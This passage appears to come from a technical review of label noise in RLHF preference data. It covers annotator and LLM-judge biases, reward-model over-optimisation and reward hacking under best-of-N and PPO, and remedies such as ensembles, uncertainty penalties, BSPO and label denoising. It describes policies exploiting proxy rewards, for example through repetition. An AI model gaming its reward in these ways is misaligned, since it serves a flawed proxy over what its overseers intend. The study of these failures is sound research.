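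Near ties are pairs in which the answers are about equally good. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and one answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in while the other asks what kind of program. The estimated preference strength is 0.0027, so the label is practically a coin flip, but it isn't wrong. Ties are common when annotators can record them. They make up 26% of annotations in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which presumably removed many near ties.

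The chance of an error can also depend on the content. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give the example of a user who wants to move a meeting to 10 AM. One answer moves it to 10 AM and the other says 2 PM, so hardly anyone would choose the wrong one. Mistakes are much more likely on one of OpenAI's summarisation pairs, in which a dog owner writes at length about fleas and says that only a product called Comfortis has worked. One summary claims that fleas are becoming resistant to most products "(including Comfortis)", and an annotator who skimmed the post could easily miss the error. A single noise rate for the whole dataset would therefore be too high for easy pairs like the first and too low for pairs like the second.

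Many annotators can also make the same mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them to reward honesty. Confident answers can also mislead annotators. In a test pair written by Anthropic's researchers, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other gives a polished explanation that wrongly says there are 270 electors. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. Reward models trained on the crowdworkers' choices scored the polished answer much higher, though this may be partly because their training data included no answers written by people. Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* also lists flattery, formatting and the opening words of an answer as common sources of bias.

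Labelers' preference for longer text is harder to classify. OpenAI's labelers rated the first three sentences of news articles at 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written reference summaries at 5.54. The three sentences were 50% longer, and adjusting for length removed about four-fifths of their lead. But in the 20 comparisons with the largest gaps, the researchers found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article, so the labelers had good reasons for much of what looked like a bias.

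Finally, some people vote in bad faith or without reading. If one chatbot says 17 × 3 is 51 and another says 41, a spammer or a bot votes at random, while someone who recognises the second chatbot's style and wants to promote it votes for 41. Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from anonymous chatbots, is vulnerable to both kinds of vote. The scale of the problem in preference data is poorly documented. Anthropic says only that it banned a small number of workers for very low-quality data, and that spot checks suggested lower quality among workers it had selected less strictly.

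### Language models as judges

Developers often replace annotators with a language model, which has biases of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* measured several of them in 2023. Shown two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. The experimenters also padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9%. On ten maths questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on at least one problem it could solve when asked separately. Having it solve each problem first and then showing it that solution as a reference cut the failures to 3. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, but the data were too limited to establish this.

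Newer language-model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and language models judged whether answers met each listed criterion. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.589 between experts and 0.535 to 0.605 between the models and the experts. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 matched the average human rating considerably better than individual crowdworkers matched the average of the other crowdworkers.

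Agreement with people does not show that a judge is right, since a judge that favours long answers will agree with annotators who also favour them. A single judge may label an entire dataset, so any bias it has affects every label. Developers can remove some of the effect of answer order by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and treating inconsistent verdicts as ties.

### When disagreement is not a defect

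In a second example from *CleanRM*, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy. The paper calls both reasonable, but then assumes that practical help is the true preference and treats votes for empathy as noise. That assumption is a decision about whose preferences count, and data can't show whether it is right.

One of OpenAI's hard cases is similar. A woman writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers more of her post but overstates her doubts, while the other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. Labelers can agree more when asked about one quality at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on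 safety, so some of the disagreement was probably about how to weigh the two.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If annotators extend the developers' judgement, departing from that judgement is an error. If they provide evidence about what is helpful, disagreement means the evidence is mixed. If they have the authority to decide, a minority vote is as legitimate as any other. The paper places Anthropic's 2022 work in the evidence category, because Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. By that standard, the workers were not necessarily wrong in the 37% of cases where they and the researchers disagreed.

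### Why the kind of error matters

Majority voting lowers the error rate when annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator is wrong 17% of the time, the majority vote is wrong 7.7% of the time with three annotators and 3.7% with five. But if all annotators are wrong about the same 20% of pairs, the error rate stays at 20% or higher no matter how many vote.

Most pairs have only one label, so the reward model has to average labels across similar pairs. Suppose careful annotators would prefer answers with a certain feature 80% of the time, and random slips then reverse 20% of the labels. The labels still favor answers with the feature in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learned score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75 but still favors the feature. More data will make the direction of the difference more certain but won't restore its original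 size.

When errors are shared, more data makes things worse because the reward model learns the wrong preference more reliably. If 70% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points with 100 such pairs and 0.46 with 10,000. Random spam behaves like random slips, while a coordinated campaign or a biased AI judge produces shared errors.

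OpenAI's results with its summarisation data fit the idea that random noise does limited harm. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was still more accurate when trained with them than without them. Leaving out labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

### What developers disclose

The older projects describe their checks in some detail. OpenAI trained its summarisation labelers on shared examples, drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a common pool, and dismissed the weakest labelers. But it usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Anthropic judged its crowdworkers mainly by the quality of their conversations, and when it first evaluated them, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of its data. A habit shared by a few of those workers could therefore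 have affected much of the dataset.

Public data has grown since then. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses 155,577 human-labelled pairs from two Arena releases, after removing ties and longer conversations, and makes a second version labelled by a language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and machine annotation. People checked 500 of its machine-written descriptions of preference pairs and found over 90% agreement on the category and on how controversial the topic was, but this check did not cover the preferences themselves.

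Much less is known about the data behind leading models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets that developers have released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Companies typically buy preference data from vendors, whose standard contracts often prohibit publishing it. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. Developers also have not disclosed the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

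## Does label noise make over-optimisation worse, and what counters it without changing the data?

Random label errors make over-optimisation worse, though it also occurs without them. Three groups have tested this by having a gold reward model label pairs of answers and then reversing a quarter of the labels at random. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, chose that rate because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. But if annotators err independently, they disagree 25% of the time when only about 15% of their labels are wrong. With 25% wrong, they would disagree on 37.5% of pairs. The added noise is therefore heavier than the human noise it is meant to represent, and simpler, because random reversals include none of the mistakes that annotators share.

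### What random reversals do to the scores

Suppose a clean label would favour answer a over answer b with probability p, and an independent error reverses it with probability ε. The recorded label then favours a with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between two answers is log(p / (1 − p)), and this is what 25% noise does to it:

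| Clean preference | Recorded preference | Clean score difference | Recorded score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

With 25% label noise, the fitted difference between two answers compared directly can't exceed log 3, or 1.10, however much better one is. Strong preferences therefore shrink the most, which can put answers in the wrong order when annotators never compare them with each other. Suppose answer A is 4 points better than a poor answer, and annotators compare A only with that answer. The fitted difference is 1.05. Answer B is only 3 points better than the poor answer, but annotators compare both with a third answer halfway between them. Each 1.5-point difference shrinks to 0.66, so B ends up 1.32 points above the poor answer and ahead of A.

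Apart from such distortions, smaller score differences do little harm. If every difference shrank by the same factor, best-of-N would still pick the same answer. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty would be larger relative to the rewards. If differences shrank from 2.20 to 0.85, for example, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 would have the same effect as a coefficient of 0.26 with the original differences. With unlimited data, random label reversals would therefore keep the policy closer to its starting point.

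The expected loss on a pair whose label has a 25% chance of being reversed equals the loss with a soft label of 0.75. The noise does harm because real datasets are finite and each label in them is either right or wrong. A reward model can memorise a wrong label, and a small group of similar pairs may by chance contain mostly wrong ones. Noise at this rate also halves the distance between one half and the probability that a label favours a given answer, so it takes at least four times as many labels to establish, with the same confidence, which answer people prefer. By that measure, 46,000 pairs with 25% noise are worth at most 11,500 clean ones.

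An error rate above one half in one kind of pair reverses the preference the reward model learns for that kind. Suppose annotators mislabel 70% of the pairs in which a confident wrong answer is set against a hesitant correct one, and 20% of all other pairs. If the first kind makes up a tenth of the data, the overall error rate is again 25%. But in those pairs, a clean preference of 90% for the correct answer becomes a recorded preference of 34%, so the reward model learns to prefer the confident wrong answer. None of the experiments with random reversals covers this case.

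### Over-optimisation with and without added noise

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic comparison of clean and noisy labels. Its gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers used these pairs to build datasets of 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 examples, each in a clean version and one with 25% of the labels reversed. On each version they trained four 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in random seed. Each proxy then chose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

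In some runs with clean labels, the gold reward rose and then fell as the number of draws grew. This rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data, which is consistent with noise acting like a loss of data. Khalaf and colleagues report these comparisons only as curves, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Results also varied a lot between runs. With some proxies, the gold reward fell from the first extra draw, while with others it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only after many draws.

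Hacking was less apparent with larger datasets, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest that their definition of hacking may be part of the reason. They count hacking only when the gold reward rises before it falls, which excludes a proxy that does harm from the start. Less hacking by this definition therefore doesn't always mean better answers.

Coste and colleagues, whose answers and training code the 2025 experiment reused, had already found that label noise made over-optimisation easier to see. With clean labels, they had difficulty observing it under best-of-N even with 12,500 draws, so they used noisy labels. Both experiments trained each proxy for five passes over its data, which may have given the proxies more chance to memorise reversed labels than a single pass would. Nobody has separated the effect of memorisation from that of the information lost to noise.

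Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with other models and data in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained 2-billion-parameter proxies on 20,000 pairs that a 7-billion-parameter gold model had labelled. Reversing 25% of the labels worsened over-optimisation for most of the reward models they compared, under both best-of-N and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. When PPO used the standard reward models, the gold reward began to fall early in training even without added noise.

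Over-optimisation is hard to predict from a proxy's performance on held-out pairs. Among five proxies that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. Label noise may do less damage to the overall trend than to individual runs. In the September 2026 experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward grew with the amount of data along much the same curve even when about a third of the labels were wrong.

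### Choosing how hard to optimise

The simplest remedy is to stop before the gold reward falls. For best-of-N, this means choosing N well. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, the gold reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the share of the starting policy's answers that the proxy scores lower. The best answers are at about the 92nd percentile, and anything the proxy rates higher is worse. The average gold reward from best-of-N is then proportional to

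N / ((N + 12)(N + 13))

It peaks at 12 or 13 draws. With 100 draws, it has fallen to 40% of the peak.

A related method, soft best-of-N, draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward). The choice is random when λ is 0 and becomes ordinary best-of-N when λ is very large. In a test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5%. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

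To find the right N or λ, developers would need gold scores for a sample of answers, either from new human judgements or from a more expensive judge that they trust. The calibration algorithm also relies on a theorem that the average gold reward has at most one turning point as N grows. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which can't be right. If the gold reward at percentile u is u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, the average peaks at 0.70 when N = 6, drops to 0.29 around N = 170, and rises to 0.53 at N = 1,000. When there are several turning points, the algorithm could settle on the wrong one.

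### Using several reward models

Choosing a stopping point leaves the proxy's errors in place. An ensemble tries to detect them by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data. The models differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order in which they saw the examples. The three ways of combining their scores were:

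- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0, and all give another answer 2.4. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2.4, because one model rates it very highly. The second answer ranks higher under both the lowest score, by 2.4 to 1.9, and the variance penalty with λ at 0.5, by 2.4 to 1.88. These two rules are called conservative because a very high score from one model isn't enough to rank an answer first.

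Under best-of-N, neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, with or without label noise, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With clean labels, all three rules ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and with 25% noise the improvement was up to 75%.

That difference overstates how much more useful ensembles become when labels are noisy, because a percentage gain looks larger when the single models it is measured against do badly. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single model's answer to the same prompt. For 44-million-parameter proxies under best-of-N, the variance-penalised ensemble won 57.2% of these comparisons with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. The mean ensemble won 57.8% with noisy labels, so by this count its over-optimisation barely hurt its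 performance.

Under best-of-N, the largest proxies benefited most by far, though the gain did not rise steadily with size. With 25% noise, the win rates of the variance penalty over single models were:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

Under PPO, the conservative rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward, and the result held when training continued for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Gao and colleagues had found that the KL penalty was no better than stopping early, so its benefit here seems to depend on the reward it is combined with.

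With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores was much higher from the start than with clean ones. It grew about 2.5 times as PPO maximised the mean score, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Maximising the mean evidently led the policy to exploit the proxy through answers on which the members disagreed.

In sample answers, conservative ensembles reduced repetition, which the proxy rewarded by mistake, but did not make the answers reliable. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with a single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub for many airlines. The two policies trained with conservative ensembles repeated themselves less, but one put the airport 43 miles from the city and the other 70, when it is less than 20 miles away.

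### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble works only if its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links this to how reward models respond to unfamiliar answers, which all the members may overrate in the same way.

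If five models each score a bad answer two points too high, the lowest score is also two points too high and the variance is zero. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. When they account for half of the variance in the members' errors, averaging five models removes only 40% of that variance, and even an unlimited number would remove only 50%. This could be one reason ensembles stop improving as they grow. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gain from three members to four, but usually little from four to five.

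Mistakes that annotators share, such as Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for answers with broken web links, will tend to affect every model trained on their labels. Randomly flipped labels are easier for an ensemble to handle, since each model may generalise from them differently. The success of ensembles at 25% random noise is therefore weak evidence of how they would cope with a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

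### Preserving what the language model knew

Yang and colleagues used a single reward model and tried to make it generalise better. The new output layer of a reward model usually starts with random values, and training it on preferences can distort the network's hidden states, the internal representations from which it computes its output, and some of the general knowledge they contain is lost. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues kept the original text-predicting layer alongside the new one and trained both on the same hidden states:

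total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

The version they recommend includes a text loss that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer, so the network must still be able to write good answers while it learns to score them.

The method helped most on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A three-model ensemble reached 69.9% and 72.2% on the same two tests.

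Regularisation also improved the chosen answers. In best-of-N with up to 405 draws and 7-billion-parameter proxies, the regularised model reached a gold reward of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard one. With 25% of the labels reversed, its gold reward peaked above 1.0 and didn't drop much afterwards. This is somewhat surprising because the text loss also depends on the labels, so a quarter of the answers the model learns to write are the worse of the two. Presumably even those answers are good enough to preserve its general language ability.

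Two adjustments that need less compute, label smoothing and a margin in the loss, gave inconsistent results. Label smoothing gives every pair the same soft label. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, it raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered that of a 2-billion-parameter model from 64.5 to 61.1. Adding a margin lowered the larger model's score to 62.8 and raised the smaller one's to 66.1. Regularisation raised both scores, to 78.4 for the larger model and 66.8 for the smaller.

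Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random reversals may not resemble real annotation errors, and that they tested no reward model above 10 billion parameters.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Uncertainty penalties can also work with one reward model. Zhang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the final hidden state, a list of numbers e that the last layer converts into a score. For a new answer, the uncertainty is

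b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢ eᵢᵀ

The sum runs over all the answers in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and b is the same for every answer. The formula measures how well the training data covers the direction of e. Suppose there are only two directions, with 100 training answers along the first and one along the second, all of length 1. With λ and b both 1, a new answer along the first direction has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one along the second has 0.71.

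A developer could subtract this uncertainty from each answer's reward. Zhang and colleagues instead developed AdvPO, which trains the policy against the least favourable version of the last layer that is plausible given the data. The same version has to apply to all the policy's answers, so the method is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference answers.

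With a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies, ordinary PPO over-optimised on both dialogue and summarisation, while AdvPO largely did not. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies using GPT-4 and human judgements. These labels had no added noise, only whatever errors the annotators had made.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: win / tie / lose | Summaries: win / tie / lose |
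|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Ensemble of three smaller models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

On summaries, AdvPO led PPO by 57 percentage points, but only by 16 when PPO also had the reference answers, so much of the improvement probably came from those answers rather than from the treatment of uncertainty. On dialogue, where the reference answers varied more in quality, the lead was about the same whether or not PPO had them.

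Dai and colleagues go further by trying to prevent the policy from writing unfamiliar answers at all. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) trains one network both to score answers and to predict the next token, or piece of text, in the preference data. If the policy writes a token to which this network gives almost no probability at that point, BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to continuing from there. It leaves the values of other tokens unchanged, whereas a KL penalty also discourages familiar answers that the starting policy seldom wrote.

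Dai and colleagues tested whether proxy reward models are less reliable on answers containing unlikely tokens. They used the proxies to compare answers written during training with answers from the starting policy. The proxies agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time when the new answer contained no unlikely tokens, and 58.10% of the time when it contained any. Answers with unlikely tokens became more common as ordinary training went on.

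The main experiment used proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. At every proxy size, the gold reward under BSPO kept rising with the proxy reward and ended higher than under any other method tested. Most of the other methods over-optimised, including ordinary PPO and ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also stayed effective at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse.

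Neither AdvPO's uncertainty formula nor BSPO's test for unfamiliar tokens identifies wrong labels. In AdvPO's formula, M depends on which answers are in the preference data but not on which of them annotators preferred, so reversing every label would leave M unchanged if the hidden states stayed the same. An answer that closely resembles hundreds of mislabelled ones would therefore count as familiar and receive almost no penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that BSPO converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only familiar tokens. They say that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences could still lead the policy away from what people want.

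## How can training use quality signals taken from the preference data itself?

Developers have to find wrong labels before they can treat them differently, and checking every pair by hand would cost about as much as labelling the data again. The data already contain some evidence of which labels are wrong. If thousands of pairs favour detailed answers over dismissive ones, a pair that favours "That's a tough one." stands out. Some methods look for this kind of conflict between one label and the rest. Others use what annotators recorded besides their choice, or who the annotators were.

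### Estimating preference strength

Wang and colleagues train ten reward models on the same preference data, each in a different random order. For each pair of answers, they calculate d, the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other, and average it over the ten models to estimate the preference strength, μ.

For the study question, μ is −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75 across the ten models, so their scores consistently indicate that the label is backwards. For the near tie about a running routine, μ is 0.0027 with a standard deviation of 0.22. In a third pair, a user asks for a singer's home address. The preferred answer refuses, the rejected one supplies an address, and μ is 9.16.

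In OpenAI's summarisation data, μ is negative for about 15% of the training pairs, compared with about 25% in HH-RLHF. A negative μ means the ensemble disagrees with the label, so these figures are the ensemble's error rates on its training data. They would also be the labels' error rates only if the ensemble ranked every pair correctly, but reward models of this kind match only about 70% of the labels on new HH-RLHF pairs.

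### From strength to a training target

Wang and colleagues tried flipping the labels of the weakest pairs, adding a margin equal to μ, and doing both. The margin has to be inside the sigmoid, not outside it as in their printed formula. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trace the working form to Meta's Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(d − μ)

They also combined smoothing and margins in a method called label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM). It converts the strength into a soft label α = σ(μ) and trains a new reward model with

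loss = −α log σ(d) − (1 − α) log σ(−d)

The table shows the soft label for each of the three pairs and how strongly each pair pushes its own score difference at the start of training, when d is 0.

| Pair | μ | Soft label | Unadjusted force | Flip if μ < 0 | Margin of μ | LSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study question | −5.86 | 0.003 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Running routine | 0.0027 | 0.501 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
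| Home address | 9.16 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At this point the margin works like a data weight: it removes the study question and doubles the weight of the home address. But its force is σ(μ − d), which is always positive, so a margin can weaken a wrong label but never reverse it. If the model learns to rank the study question correctly, with d at −5.86, the margin version pushes it back towards the wrong label with a force of 0.5.

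LSAM's force is zero when the score difference d equals μ, the average from the ten earlier models, so it pulls d towards μ. Swapping the recorded label would change the sign of both d and μ and leave the loss unchanged, so the label has no influence once the ten models are trained. LSAM amounts to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the average output of several others, including their shared mistakes. It also takes eleven training runs instead of one, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation.

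### Are the weakest pairs really mislabelled?

Wang and colleagues checked the strengths against GPT-4's labels for the HH-RLHF validation set, sorting the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. Flipping the labels in the lowest group would therefore make 83.6% of them match GPT-4's. The ten reward models hadn't trained on these pairs, so memorised labels can't explain the pattern. This comparison is the best evidence for the method, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias, such as one towards longer answers.

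A separate reward model was also trained on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two had about 50% accuracy. Flipping the labels in the two weakest tenths raised accuracy to about the level reached with normal data.

I find this second test less convincing. The validation labels came from the same annotators, and the weakest pairs are by construction the ones that contradict those annotators' usual choices. A model trained only on these pairs will learn the reverse pattern and score below chance, even if most annotators made the same mistake and the weakest pairs were the ones labeled correctly.

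On the full dataset, the accuracy of an ordinary reward model peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, whether measured on the original validation labels, GPT-4's labels, or the subset where the two agreed. Accuracy fell less with a margin alone, and it stayed stable with LSAM or when the labels of the weakest tenth were flipped. The ordinary model peaked higher than these denoising methods only on the original labels, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fitting noise.

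One pass through the roughly 153,000 training pairs, in batches of 32, takes about 4,800 steps, so the decline begins at about the time the model starts to see the same pairs again. Stopping after one pass would avoid most of the decline, and Wang and colleagues stopped there when they chose reward models for policy training. At that point the methods differ in accuracy by at most a few percentage points, so most of the stability the methods add comes in later passes, which developers can skip.

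### Should training keep only the clearest pairs?

If near ties carry little information, developers could drop them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for this from the loss function. Suppose many annotators had compared two answers and a share p of them preferred the recorded winner. The loss would then be −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). A single label replaces p with 1, which changes the loss by (1 − p)d. Lin and colleagues write the average square of this error as

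[ Var(p) + (1 − mean of p)² ] × mean of d²

The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend data with large, consistent differences.

The step to this product requires p and d to vary independently, but Lin and colleagues estimate p as σ(d). The error for one pair is then dσ(−d), which is 0.001 for the running routine, peaks at 0.28 when d is about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at d = 3. By this measure, near ties cause almost no error. The gradient gives a better reason to drop them, because using a single label changes the force by 1 − p, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.05 at d = 3.

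In the experiments, a reward model trained on all the data scored the pairs, and new reward models were then trained on only the fraction with the largest absolute score differences. The filter ignores the sign of the difference, so it would count the study question, with its difference of 5.86, as excellent data and keep the wrong label. A check of 512 training pairs suggests that ignoring the sign matters. GPT-4 judged each pair 12 times and agreed with only 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, and with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

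Filtering raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average of σ(d) on test pairs, but actual accuracy stayed about the same. Calibrated accuracy can rise just because scores spread out. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly has a calibrated accuracy of 59% if every score difference is 1 point, and 68% if every difference is 3 points. The reward models hadn't become noticeably better at choosing between answers, even though the policies trained with them scored better in GPT-4's evaluations.

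Wang and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. When they trained only on the strongest tenth of pairs, the training loss fell quickly while the validation loss rose, and accuracy was lower than with some weaker tenths. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, an earlier version of their work, attributes this to surface patterns. For example, a model could fit many pairs like the home address one by rewarding any refusal.

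The two findings are compatible because they concern different amounts of data. Lin and colleagues' policies did best when the reward model had trained on 40 to 60% of the pairs, depending on the language model. With less than about half of the pairs, results tended to get worse, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining preferences had become too simple. Removing near ties helps up to a point, after which the loss of variety does more harm than the noise did.

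Giving every pair in the strongest tenth a soft label of 0.8 slowed overfitting at first, but accuracy later declined. A uniform soft label trains the model toward the same score difference, 1.39, in every pair. LSAM worked better on these pairs, probably because it limits each difference without making them all equal.

### Judging labels with a model trained on them

The main objection to preference strength is that it is circular, since the models used to judge the labels were trained on those same labels. The usual reply is that independent errors are harder to fit than real patterns. Thousands of pairs may train a model to prefer useful advice over an unhelpful reply, and their effects on its parameters add up. Independent errors, such as misclicks, push the parameters in unrelated directions, so they don't reinforce each other.

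*Two Minds Better Than One* tracked individual HH-RLHF pairs over several training passes. One group had high loss and low accuracy throughout, and probably contains both mislabelled and difficult pairs. Another had unstable losses and nearly random predictions, and many of its pairs contained responses that people found hard to tell apart. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost together during the first pass. The model had memorised few individual labels by then, so its score for a pair mostly reflected what it had learned from other pairs.

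In later passes over the data, training accuracy kept rising but validation accuracy didn't. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, it gives that label a high strength, as it would a correct one, so estimates from a model trained for too long would miss the error. Developers could also rule out memorisation by training on half the data and scoring the other half.

Neither precaution helps with errors that annotators share. Suppose that in one kind of pair, annotators choose a confident wrong answer over the correct one 70% of the time. The ten models will learn to score the wrong answer higher, by about 0.85 points if they fit the proportions exactly. The correct 30% of labels then have negative strengths, and flipping them raises the label error rate from 70% to 100%. LSAM gives the wrong answer a soft label of 0.7 in every such pair, which preserves the bias without amplifying it.

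Flipping labels has the opposite effect when the errors are random. If 20% of labels are wrong for a type of pair with an obvious right answer, the models still learn the correct preference, and flipping can remove all the errors. LSAM again leaves the learned difference unchanged at 1.39 points and only removes the incentive to memorise exceptions. Flipping therefore helps most when the majority is right and harms most when it is wrong. It also overwrites legitimate minority preferences, turning a 70–30 split into a false consensus.

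### Correcting for a known error rate

It is also possible to correct for noise without judging any individual pair. If every label has the same independent chance ε of being reversed, the standard correction, familiar from work on noisy classification, replaces the ordinary loss ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) with

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where ℓ(−d) is the loss with the label reversed.

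To see why this is unbiased, let d be the lead of the answer that a correct label would favour. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the formula applies as written. With probability ε it is reversed, and ℓ(d) and ℓ(−d) swap places. In the average over both cases, the coefficients are

for ℓ(d): [ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] / (1 − 2ε) = 1

for ℓ(−d): [ −ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) ] / (1 − 2ε) = 0

so the expected corrected loss equals the loss with clean labels.

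Because ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, the correction simplifies to

corrected loss = ℓ(d) − εd / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.25, the corrected loss is ℓ(d) − d/2. The force on the score difference d is then 1.5 − σ(d), as if the label were 1.5 instead of 1. Label smoothing would use 0.75. Noise shrinks the score differences, and smoothing leaves them small, whereas the correction is meant to restore their original size by increasing the force for every label, whether right or wrong.

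Suppose a model scores the better answer 3 points higher in each of four similar pairs, three labeled correctly and one labeled wrongly. Each correct label widens the gap with a force of 0.55, and the wrong one narrows it with a force of 1.45. The net force is 0.19, or 0.047 per pair, exactly what four correct labels would give. The forces cancel this way only if the pairs affect the same parameters, and a large network can instead fit each pair separately.

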